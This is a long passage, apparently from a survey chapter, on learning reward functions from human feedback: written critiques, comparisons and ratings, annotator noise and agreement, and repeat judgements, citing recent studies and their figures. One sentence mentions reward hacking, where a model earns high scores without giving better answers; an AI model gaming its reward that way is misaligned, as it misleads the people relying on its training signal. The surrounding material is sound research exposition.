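An annotator who marks one answer as "much better" than another reports how strong the preference is but not the reason for it. In the painkiller example, a learner couldn't tell from a thumbs down on answer C whether the annotator objected to the dose, the tone or the length. An annotator who writes "the dose is ten times too high" gives the reason, which the learner can also apply to answers nobody has judged. Any other answer that recommends the same dose is just as dangerous, however well written, while one that recommends a tenth of it may be fine.

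Annotators can also use written comments to specify when a judgement applies. "Too technical for a patient" leaves open that the same answer would suit a pharmacist. Without such comments, a learner can misinterpret people's choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, a public dataset of comparisons. Sustainability probably had little to do with the questions, since three quarters of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning and so unlikely to be hostile to environmentalism. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise it everywhere, even on questions about the environment. A comment such as "I asked for cheap hotels" would have made the objection clear.

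### Asking which features mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations into extra training data. In the main task, a learner inferred which mushrooms a person preferred. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, shape and smell. Suppose someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and mentions only colour and shape when explaining why. The learner assumes that the other four features made no difference, and swaps them between the two mushrooms in every possible combination. If all four differ, one comparison becomes 16, and the mushroom with A's colour and shape is preferred in each.

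The researchers also asked which mushroom was better on each feature. In both simulations and a study with 36 recruited participants, the learner needed fewer examples with both additions than with plain comparisons, especially when few features mattered. Participants who gave descriptions didn't take significantly longer or report more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

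The participants had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had told them exactly which features made a mushroom tasty. People who judge a chatbot's answers have to work out their own reasons.

The method also treats features the annotator doesn't mention as unimportant. An annotator who writes only about the dose may not care about a misspelling, may not have noticed it, or may have thought it too minor to mention beside a poisonous dose. Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming only that the unmentioned features didn't matter in that particular comparison. That is reasonable for the misspelling, since swapping it between a safe answer and a dangerous one wouldn't change which is better. But if the annotator overlooks a serious fault in the preferred answer, the swaps give the learner several examples in which the fault appears not to matter.

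### When text speeds up learning

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculated how much the content of feedback can matter. In their example, a learner looks for a solution with $L$ steps and has $K$ options for each step. After every attempt it receives one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | 5 steps, 10 options each |
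|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $K^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $K \times L$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

The transfer eluder dimension measures difficulty. It is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, for each attempt, two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but predict clearly different rewards. The last column ignores constant factors. A thumbs down is feedback of the first kind, "the dose is wrong" is close to the second, and "the dose should be a tenth of this" is close to the third.

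The theory assumes that the learner can work out how good any answer would be under each hypothesis about what the annotator wants, and can check whether a critique fits a hypothesis. It also assumes that the true hypothesis fits the critiques at least as well, on average, as any other. Biased critics break this last assumption. If annotators keep praising long answers as "thorough" when the extra length is padding, the hypothesis that length is valuable will fit their comments better than the true hypothesis does, and more comments will strengthen the error.

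Text is guaranteed to be no harder to learn from than a numerical reward if it also separates hypotheses that disagree about the reward. Write $r_\eta(a)$ for the value of answer $a$ under the true hypothesis $\eta$, $\eta'$ for any rival, and $\ell(a,o,\eta')$ for how badly the rival fits the critique $o$. The condition is that for some constant $C$,

$$|r_\eta(a)-r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,o,\eta')-\ell_{\min}(a)\big]$$

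where $\ell_{\min}(a)$ is the best fit that any hypothesis achieves on average. In other words, a hypothesis that gets an answer's value wrong must also fit the critiques of that answer worse. "The dose is ten times too high" can fail this test, because it fits a value of −80 as well as a value of −800.

A learner can't infer the reward from feedback that has no connection to it. For example, if a user types "thanks" after every answer, the learner can't tell which answers the user preferred.

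A critique can also reveal the best answer without revealing any values. Xu and colleagues point out that their measure of difficulty is infinite in this case, even though the learner can simply give that answer. Like a ranking, such a critique shows which answer to give but not how much a wrong one would matter.

Xu and colleagues built a learning algorithm based on the theory and tested it on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it did better than simply prompting a language model to reason about each move. In these games, the feedback describes a definite hidden state, so the results don't show how well the assumptions hold when people comment on their own values.

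### Revising answers from critiques

One way to train a language model on critiques is to have a model rewrite the criticised text and then train on the improved version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
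3. The model writes five revisions based on the criticism.
4. The model estimates which revision best incorporates the criticism.
5. The researchers train a model to produce that revision from the post alone.

Step 3 was once a serious obstacle. In an earlier version of the work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), only the largest models could remove particular offensive words from a sentence with any regularity when told to. In the 2023 tests, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Models with 8 billion parameters can now learn from critiques of much harder tasks.

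Human evaluators then compared the trained models' summaries with summaries written by people. These are the results with 5,000 training examples:

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 22.5% |
| Trained on the original model's summaries | 27.3% |
| Trained on the annotators' own summaries | 28.9% |
| Trained on revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |

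Training on revisions did better than training on people's own summaries, but the standard errors are about 1.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The same annotators also compared pairs of summaries of the same posts. A reward model trained on 5,000 of these comparisons did better than any method in the table, but it picked the best of 64 summaries, while the models in the table wrote only one. The test therefore doesn't show which kind of feedback carried more information. Using both kinds raised the figure to 50.8% in a separate evaluation, so they were at least partly complementary.

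Much of the improvement came from rewriting itself. Evaluators preferred a revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when the model had received no critique, and 63.9% when it had. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the second figure to 69.1%. The model used the critiques, though not reliably. The chosen revisions addressed the annotator's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without the critique.

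The quality of the critiques also matters. In the 2022 work, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves and often described what the summary should include. The method beat the original model with only 100 examples of this feedback, but it did worse than the original model with 100 of the more varied critiques from hired annotators.

### What a critique costs

Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators on a smaller set of posts. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a critique 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary 195.5 seconds. A critique therefore took about three times as long as a comparison, and only 13 seconds less than writing an ideal summary. Critiquing would probably save more time on a long report or a computer program, where pointing out a fault is much quicker than rewriting the whole text.

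The experiment gave each method the same number of examples, not the same amount of annotators' time. In the time it takes to write 5,000 critiques, annotators could make about 14,800 comparisons. The reward model's accuracy rose from 67.2% with 1,000 comparisons to 73.4% with 5,000 and was still rising, so giving each method equal time might have favoured comparisons more.

Critiques written by a language model are far cheaper. *Text2Grad* (2025) reports that annotating a training example with GPT-4o costs about a tenth of a cent. A developer who uses them learns what the model marks as a fault, which may differ from what people would object to.

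### A dataset of human critiques

NVIDIA collected human critiques on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries assessed chatbot answers to general, science and programming questions, as well as answers from conversations in other languages. Each critique is 50 to 250 words long and opens with one of five verdicts, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", so it includes a rating as well as text. The published training set covers 81,642 answers. The annotators could look up facts online but were not allowed to use language models.

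As with their preference data, the researchers had three to five people judge each answer and kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most. They also dropped cases where even those three disagreed widely. In the examples they inspected, a lone dissenter was usually mistaken. But when a fault is hard to spot, the filter can discard a correct critique. For example, if four annotators call a medical answer perfectly helpful and a fifth notices a dangerous dose, the filter removes the only critique that identifies the error.

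A separate group of annotators then edited some of the answers to fix the reported faults. At first, many ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked, so the researchers had to send the work back. A reader's own opinions can replace the critic's even when both are human.

Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to revise answers from them. To see whether the critiques helped, they also trained an editing model that never saw any. Both versions revised the answers of a model with 70 billion parameters:

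| Benchmark score | Unedited | Edited without critiques | Edited with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (easy questions) | 57.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| MT-Bench (medium) | 8.98 | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Arena-Hard (hard) | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 |

On easy questions, a general instruction to improve the answer worked better than specific criticism. Critiques helped on hard questions, although the margins of error for the two editing models overlap. This fits the theory, since knowing where an answer went wrong is most useful when it could have gone wrong in many places. Many of the critiques described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement, which may also have affected the results. When the researchers generated more critiques and favoured those containing words such as "however" and "lack", the Arena-Hard score rose further.

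### Turning critiques into scores

Most reward models output a number, so developers often convert critiques into numbers before training. *RLBFF* (2025) converts the HelpSteer3 critiques into yes-or-no judgements on named principles. A critique of the dangerous painkiller answer might become "accurate dosage: no" and "clear wording: yes". The paper argues that naming the principle leaves less room for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers. *Text2Grad* instead attaches rewards to passages of the answer, so it could penalise only the sentence that gives the dose.

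Neither conversion determines how much each fault should count. Suppose the principles are accurate dosage, clear wording and correct spelling. The dangerous answer and the misspelled answer each fail one principle, so they tie if the principles have equal weight. To match the values in the example, dosage would need 90 times the weight of spelling, and the learner can't get that number from "the dose is ten times too high" and "one word is misspelled". If an annotator added "this could kill someone", a language model would probably treat the fault as serious, but it would be using its own estimate of how much worse a death is than a misspelling.

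In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices by the interpreter matter. They used lists of written principles to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, the model judged the answers on each principle separately, and the prediction was the answer favored by the majority of the principles. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models.

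Different language models also interpret the same principle differently, partly because the wording is vague. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. After the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote others using cases where they had worked or failed, agreement between the two ways of applying a list rose to 78%.

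A developer who replaces the model that interprets written critiques may change the inferred reward function without collecting any new feedback. The developer could estimate the size of the change by having several models interpret the same sample of critiques.

### Training on the text itself

Some newer methods keep the critique as text during training. One kind of reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. If training rewards only the correct choice, a model that guesses will get the reward half the time, whatever it writes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Qwen-Character Team, Alibaba, 2026) also rewards the model for writing a critique similar to a person's. The resulting reward models consistently beat those trained on choices alone. The method still depends on what the human critic noticed, because a model that finds a fault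 the person missed gets no reward for it.

Another approach uses no numerical scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce answers that match given feedback. After training on many answers paired with comments such as "accurate but hard to follow", the model can respond to a request for an "accurate and clear" answer, even if that combination never appeared in training. The developer still has to decide which comments to ask for, and what to do when no answer would earn all of them.

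Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compared training with and without critiques on the same tasks. They wanted to improve the model's first attempts, since users rarely want to criticise a draft before getting a good answer. Adding critiques to the conversation and rewarding both the first and second attempts didn't achieve this. On logic puzzles, first attempts were right 35% of the time after this training, compared with 37% after training on rewards alone.

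They therefore tried two other methods. In the first, the model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the second answer when it sees only the original question. The adjustment is stronger the further the second answer's reward exceeds the average reward of first attempts. If 20% of first attempts and all second attempts are right, each second answer beats that average by 0.8. The usual method compares second attempts with each other, so the model would learn nothing from them because their rewards are all the same.

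In the second method, the model learns to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary training on rewards. Both methods did better than rewards alone:

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Learning from second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
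| Story writing (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Critiques are particularly useful when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to earn one reward, and until then every failure gives it the same feedback. With critiques, it can learn something different from each failure. The gains were much smaller on the mathematics tests, whose problems differed more from the training problems.

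A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, while the learner had 8 billion, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. The first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered, but that content could include hints about the solution.

Training still used numerical rewards to determine which answers were good. The critiques helped the model find high-scoring answers, but the experiment doesn't test whether a learner could infer people's values from critiques alone. *More Than a Score* (2026) applies a similar combination of rewards and verbal guidance to recommender systems.

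### Do stated reasons explain people's choices?

Critiques can mislead a learner if people don't know why they prefer one answer to another. Movva and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on how poorly people describe their own reasoning. One way to check is to infer people's reasons from their choices and compare them with the reasons they give.

Movva and colleagues did this in three steps. They first converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other in each pair. They then trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe these differences using 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. Finally, they used a language model to name the features, and a regression to estimate how much each raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, after allowing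 for length. Typical features were "uses emojis" and "refuses user's request".

Across seven datasets, these features explained a good part of people's choices. The researchers measured predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which the first answer won gets a higher score than one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5, the features reached 0.672, and an ordinary reward model reached 0.766, so a short list of named features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, where the reasons for a choice are often easier to identify but harder to capture with this method.

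The annotators had also explained their choices for 5,000 pairs, and the researchers hadn't used these explanations to find the features. The explanation matched at least one of the features that applied to the pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen features that didn't apply.

Matches support annotators' stated reasons less than they seem to. The features that apply to a pair are the ways its two answers differ, whether or not those differences affected the choice, so a match shows only that the annotator mentioned a real difference. An annotator who chose an answer for its confident tone but credited its practical advice would still produce a match if the answers differed in how practical they were.

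*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) recovers reasons in a form closer to a critique. A language model looks at pairs of answers and proposes written principles that would explain the annotators' choices. The method then merges similar principles, tests them and keeps the most useful. The researchers score the final list by how often a language model applying it makes the same choices as the annotators. Clifford and colleagues found that such lists reproduced 64.5% of choices on new pairs, and 65.5% after they improved the principles. Guessing would give 50%. No list could reach 100%, since annotators often disagree with each other, but the result leaves plenty of room for reasons that the principles don't capture.

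Clifford and colleagues found that lists with substantially different content could reproduce people's choices with similar accuracy. A list that predicts choices therefore may not give the reasons behind them, just as an annotator's explanation may not.

Recovered features can still reveal preferences that people might not put in writing. In votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A user might explain such a vote as "it didn't answer my question", which is true but leaves out that the question was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores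 hardly changed.

A more direct way to test a stated reason is to correct only the fault the annotator named and ask them to judge the answer again. If an annotator says they rejected the painkiller answer because of its dose, but also rejects a copy with the correct dose, the dose was not their only objection.

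## Measuring annotator noise under each format

Having an annotator judge the same item twice can test their stated reasons and show how much of their judgement is noise. Someone who prefers answer A on Monday and answer B on Thursday, without any new information, has made at least one choice that the answers' values don't explain. Most preference datasets have no such repeats. Their developers report how often different annotators agree, which mixes noise with real differences of opinion.

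### Errors that average out and errors that don't

More judgements average out random errors but not systematic ones, which push the same way every time. Each format has its own typical errors:

| Format | Typical errors | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary approval | The annotator's threshold drifts during a session | Shuffling the items |
| Comparison | The annotator favours the answer shown first, or guesses when forced to choose | Random order, a tie option |
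| Rating | Annotators use the scale differently, or anchor on an earlier item or a displayed score | Random items for each annotator, an adjustment for each one's average, hidden scores |
| Written critique | The annotator leaves out a fault or describes it vaguely | Several critics, a request to quote the faulty passage |

Shuffling the order of the answers turns a systematic error into a random one. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.5, and whichever answer comes first seems better by 1 than it is. If B always comes first, A wins only 38% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data wrongly puts B ahead by 0.5. If the order is random, A wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 60% overall. The model then correctly puts A ahead, by 0.4 instead of the true 0.5.

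Annotators' thresholds can also drift during the day. If annotators grow stricter as they tire, and they judge an old chatbot in the morning and a new one in the afternoon, the new one will look worse than it is. Mixing the two chatbots' answers throughout the day avoids this because the drift then affects both.

Under any format, shuffling can't remove an error that comes from the answer itself, such as when a confident tone leads most annotators to miss a wrong dose.

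Omissions in critiques are hard to count because nobody has a full list of the faults, but they can be estimated with the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose one critic finds six faults in a long report and another, working separately, finds five, three of which are the same. The second critic found half of the first critic's faults, so the second critic's five are probably about half of the total, which would be ten. Together the critics found eight, so they probably missed about two. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

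### What an agreement rate measures

Two annotators who each approve 95% of answers at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each of the two annotators gave each answer as often as before, but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of annotators, and on a numbered scale it can weight disagreements by their size.

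Correcting for chance agreement matters most for approvals, because people often approve nearly everything. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0. The high agreement shows that most pairs were acceptable, but not that the annotators could recognise a bad one.

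An annotator's consistency also differs from their accuracy. A person who picks their preferred answer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

### Agreement between people in recent datasets

Published figures for annotator noise in comparisons vary widely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had them compare research ideas, and *TaP* (2025) had them choose between chatbot answers. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a set protocol that allowed two kinds of tie. For ratings, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) collected nine people's ratings of 300 generated answers.

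| Format | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether a user's preference applies to a situation (*PairPref*) | 99% (kappa 0.99) |
| Comparison | Persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% (alpha 0.12) |
| Comparison | Research ideas, ties allowed (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 44% |
| Comparison | Chatbot answers, ties allowed (*TaP*) | nearly 80% |
| Comparison | Items under a set protocol (*Enhancing LLM Metacognition*) | kappa 0.67 to 0.77 |
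| Rating | Similarity of meaning (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*) | alpha 0.33 |
| Rating | Similarity of form (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*) | alpha 0.61 |
| Rating | Generated answers (*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*) | mean correlation 0.97 |

Agreement varies so widely within each format that the task must matter more than the format. Annotators agree more when the question has a fairly definite answer than when it is a matter of taste. So a developer can't choose a format by looking up which one had the highest agreement in someone else's dataset.

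A tie option makes low agreement rates harder to interpret. The people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they favoured opposite ideas in only 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one chose an idea and the other chose a tie. Forcing them to pick an idea would probably have raised the agreement rate, because some guesses would have matched by chance, but it would have added no information about the ideas.

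The nearest equivalent for critiques is a machine translation study cited in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Annotators in that study agreed more when they compared two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each one. Two annotators marking errors may notice different faults, so some disagreement is natural even when both are right.

Zhao and colleagues' own experiment is a fairer test of ratings against comparisons, because the same experts judged the same items in both formats. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, assessed 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects such as composition and colour. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical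 and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect.

The researchers collected 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their lead when the number of comparisons and ratings was equal. Some of the lead may still come from the coarseness of the scale rather than from noise, because 50 paintings can't all get different ratings on a five-level scale.

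### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has some of the few recent figures on how often people repeat their judgements of chatbot answers. Participants judged pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called one slightly better.

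With so few pairs, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A move to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent in the 68% figure, so reversals were probably rarer than 32%. But these people judged answers to their own questions, so differences between people can't explain any of the inconsistency.

Ratings vary too. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Collecting Human Uncertainty in Predictive Data Mining*, had people rate the same film trailers several times on a five-star scale, with other trailers in between as distractions. Only 35% rated consistently, while about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more. This variation was large enough that, in a test of three recommenders, the same recommender could come first or last depending on which round of ratings the researchers used.

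In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, by contrast, every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, even though annotators rated the two answers again after a long delay and in reverse order. Two random ratings on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the ratings were stable. The annotators often disagreed with each other about meaning, and much of that disagreement may therefore have come from stable differences in how they understood "similar". Collecting more ratings from the same people would not remove those differences.

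### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose half of all annotators choose answer A and half choose B. Everyone may be unsure and might choose differently tomorrow, or the annotators may form two camps that will never agree. The answers may also be tied or impossible to compare, and people pick one only because the form requires a choice.

A developer should respond differently in each case. If people are unsure, averaging more judgements will reveal any slight preference. If they fall into two lasting camps, the developer might need two versions of the chatbot, because pooling everyone's choices can hide how much each side cares. If the answers are tied or incomparable, the developer should ask a better question or leave the pair out.

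Saravanan and colleagues separate these cases with three quantities. For each person, they subtract the chance of preferring B from the chance of preferring A, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The average of this number over all people is the overall preference, $\mu$. Its variance is the lasting disagreement, $\tau$, which is 0 if everyone has the same leaning and 1 if half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. The third quantity, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would be neither A nor B if the form allowed it.

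| Situation | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same choice when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two lasting camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tied or incomparable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

If people without a preference pick at random when forced to choose, the share of choices that go to A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula, so anonymous forced choices can't identify them however many the developer collects. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any values fit the same data as long as

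$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For an even split, this allows any combination of lasting disagreement and hidden ties that adds up to 1 or less, so mixtures of the three situations are also possible.

### Repeats reveal lasting disagreement

A developer can measure $\tau$ by asking some annotators about the same pair twice. Record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Two choices then disagree with probability $(1 - E)/2$, where $E$ is the average of their product. For choices by two different people, $E$ is $\mu^2$. For two choices by the same person, it is $\mu^2 + \tau$, because a stable leaning affects both. Subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other gives

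$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Suppose different annotators disagree 40% of the time and the same annotator disagrees with their earlier choice 15% of the time. The difference is 0.25, so $\tau$ is 0.50. In one population that would produce these figures, 77% of people prefer A, 23% prefer B, and everyone picks the option they prefer 92% of the time. Better-trained annotators might pick their preferred option more reliably, but the 77/23 split in preferences would remain.

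The same figures leave room for hidden ties, because $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.30.

As with repeated film ratings, memory can make annotators look more consistent than they are. If they remember a third of their earlier choices and repeat them, a true inconsistency of 22.5% will look like 15%, and the developer will estimate $\tau$ at 0.50 when it is really 0.35. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduces this risk by waiting a few days and hiding the first choice. But a long wait gives annotators time to reconsider, and a considered change of mind would count as noise.

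The second showing should also reverse the order of the answers. If the order stayed the same, an annotator who always clicks on the first answer would look perfectly consistent, and the formula would count this habit as a lasting opinion. With the order reversed, that annotator would pick a different answer the second time.

Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting disagreement may come from stable but different interpretations of the task rather than from different values. If half the annotators think "better" means more accurate and the other half think it means easier to read, they will split into two groups, and clearer instructions could remove the split.

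### Abstentions reveal hidden ties

When annotators are allowed to abstain, the share who do gives $\alpha$ directly. Forced choices can mislead even about $\mu$ if people without a preference pick one answer more often than the other. Suppose A wins 60% of forced choices, but half of all responses come from people with no preference, 70% of whom choose A because it is longer. Their choices account for 35 of A's 60 percentage points. The other 25 come from the half who do have a preference, so that half is evenly split. Showing the answers in random order wouldn't help, because the bias comes from length rather than position.

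A single "no preference" button gives only a combined total for pairs of answers that are equally good and pairs that can't be compared. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons identify the share of each. This depends on annotators using the buttons as intended. Some may abstain to save effort, and the counts would wrongly include those responses.

These results suggest a procedure:

1. Collect ordinary forced choices from most annotators, with the answers in random order.
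2. Ask a random group to judge some pairs again a few days later, with the order reversed and their first choices hidden.
3. Give another random group the option to abstain.
4. If many abstain, change the question or drop the pair. If few abstain but lasting disagreement is high, consider separate versions for different users. If both are low, average the choices.

### How many repeats a developer needs

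Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many judgements are enough for the right decision in step 4. The number depends on how far $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie from the developer's cutoffs for "high" and "many". When this distance is at least 0.2, their formulas give about 15,300 forced choices, 3,800 repeated pairs of choices and 240 responses with an option to abstain for a 95% chance of being right about one pair of answers. Halving the distance quadruples all three numbers.

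No developer would collect that much data about one pair, but these numbers are sufficient rather than necessary. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 forced choices for each pair, along with 2 to 64 repeats and 2 to 64 responses with an option to abstain. Only all three kinds of data together reliably led to the right decision. The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the results confirm the mathematics but give no evidence about people.

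Estimating the average for a whole dataset takes far fewer repeats than estimating each pair separately. If a developer spreads 200 repeats over many pairs and finds that people contradict themselves 15% of the time, the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the developer also has an accurate rate of disagreement between different people, this gives the average $\tau$ to within about 0.1. That is precise enough to show whether lasting disagreement is a serious problem in the dataset, but not which pairs cause it.

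### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Annotators can judge the same answers differently when the feedback format changes. In an early test of this on language models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and separately had annotators compare the same answers in pairs. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and two answers rated 5 are tied. People judged 500 pairs in both formats, and GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000.

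| Share of pairs | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings produce a tie | 40.8% | 57.4% |
| Comparisons produce a tie | 30.9% | 47.1% |
| Both formats give the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons gave different results for nearly 60% of pairs, but most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Coarseness explains many of the ties. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57.4% of its pairs had equal ratings. Its comparisons also contain artificial ties, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its verdict.

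The figures for people are weaker evidence about format than they seem, because different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's comparisons matched the combined verdict of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side declared a tie. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so agreement was about the same when both the format and the annotators changed as when only the annotators changed. Format could still have had some effect, since the ratings and comparisons each combined three people's judgements and should have been less noisy than one person's.

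Format may also change what people pay attention to. For one pair of answers, annotators who compared them preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Seeing the answers together may matter more than whether annotators rate or compare them. When Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of both answers side by side, these conflicted with the separate ratings in 58% of pairs.

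The researchers then tested whether the format used in evaluation affects which model wins. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. People judged the chosen answers against those of a reference model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the language model's win rate:

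| Format of the evaluation | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons was clearly better when people evaluated by comparing, and slightly worse when they evaluated by rating. The difference under rating was 0.7 points on 553 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The firmer finding is that a lead of almost six points disappeared when the evaluation format changed. A developer who evaluates a model in the same format as its training data may overestimate how much the training helped.

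### AI annotators

Language models still give conflicting judgments across formats. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that Llama-3.1-70B's five-point ratings conflicted with its comparisons in 23% of pairs, again counting a tie in only one format as a conflict. This rate may be lower than GPT-3.5's 58% partly because the researchers balanced the test set to contain equal numbers of good and bad answers.

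Their remedy is to use a finer scale and average the model's scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking only the most likely score. Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. This method reduced the conflicts to 15%. Human annotators don't provide such probabilities, although Jasberg and Sizov asked people how confident they were in each star rating.

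Developers can easily measure an AI annotator's randomness by repeating a question, because the annotator doesn't remember its earlier verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's usual verdict on that pair. The models were nearly constant on many questions, but on more than a quarter, the minority verdict appeared over 20% of the time. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50.

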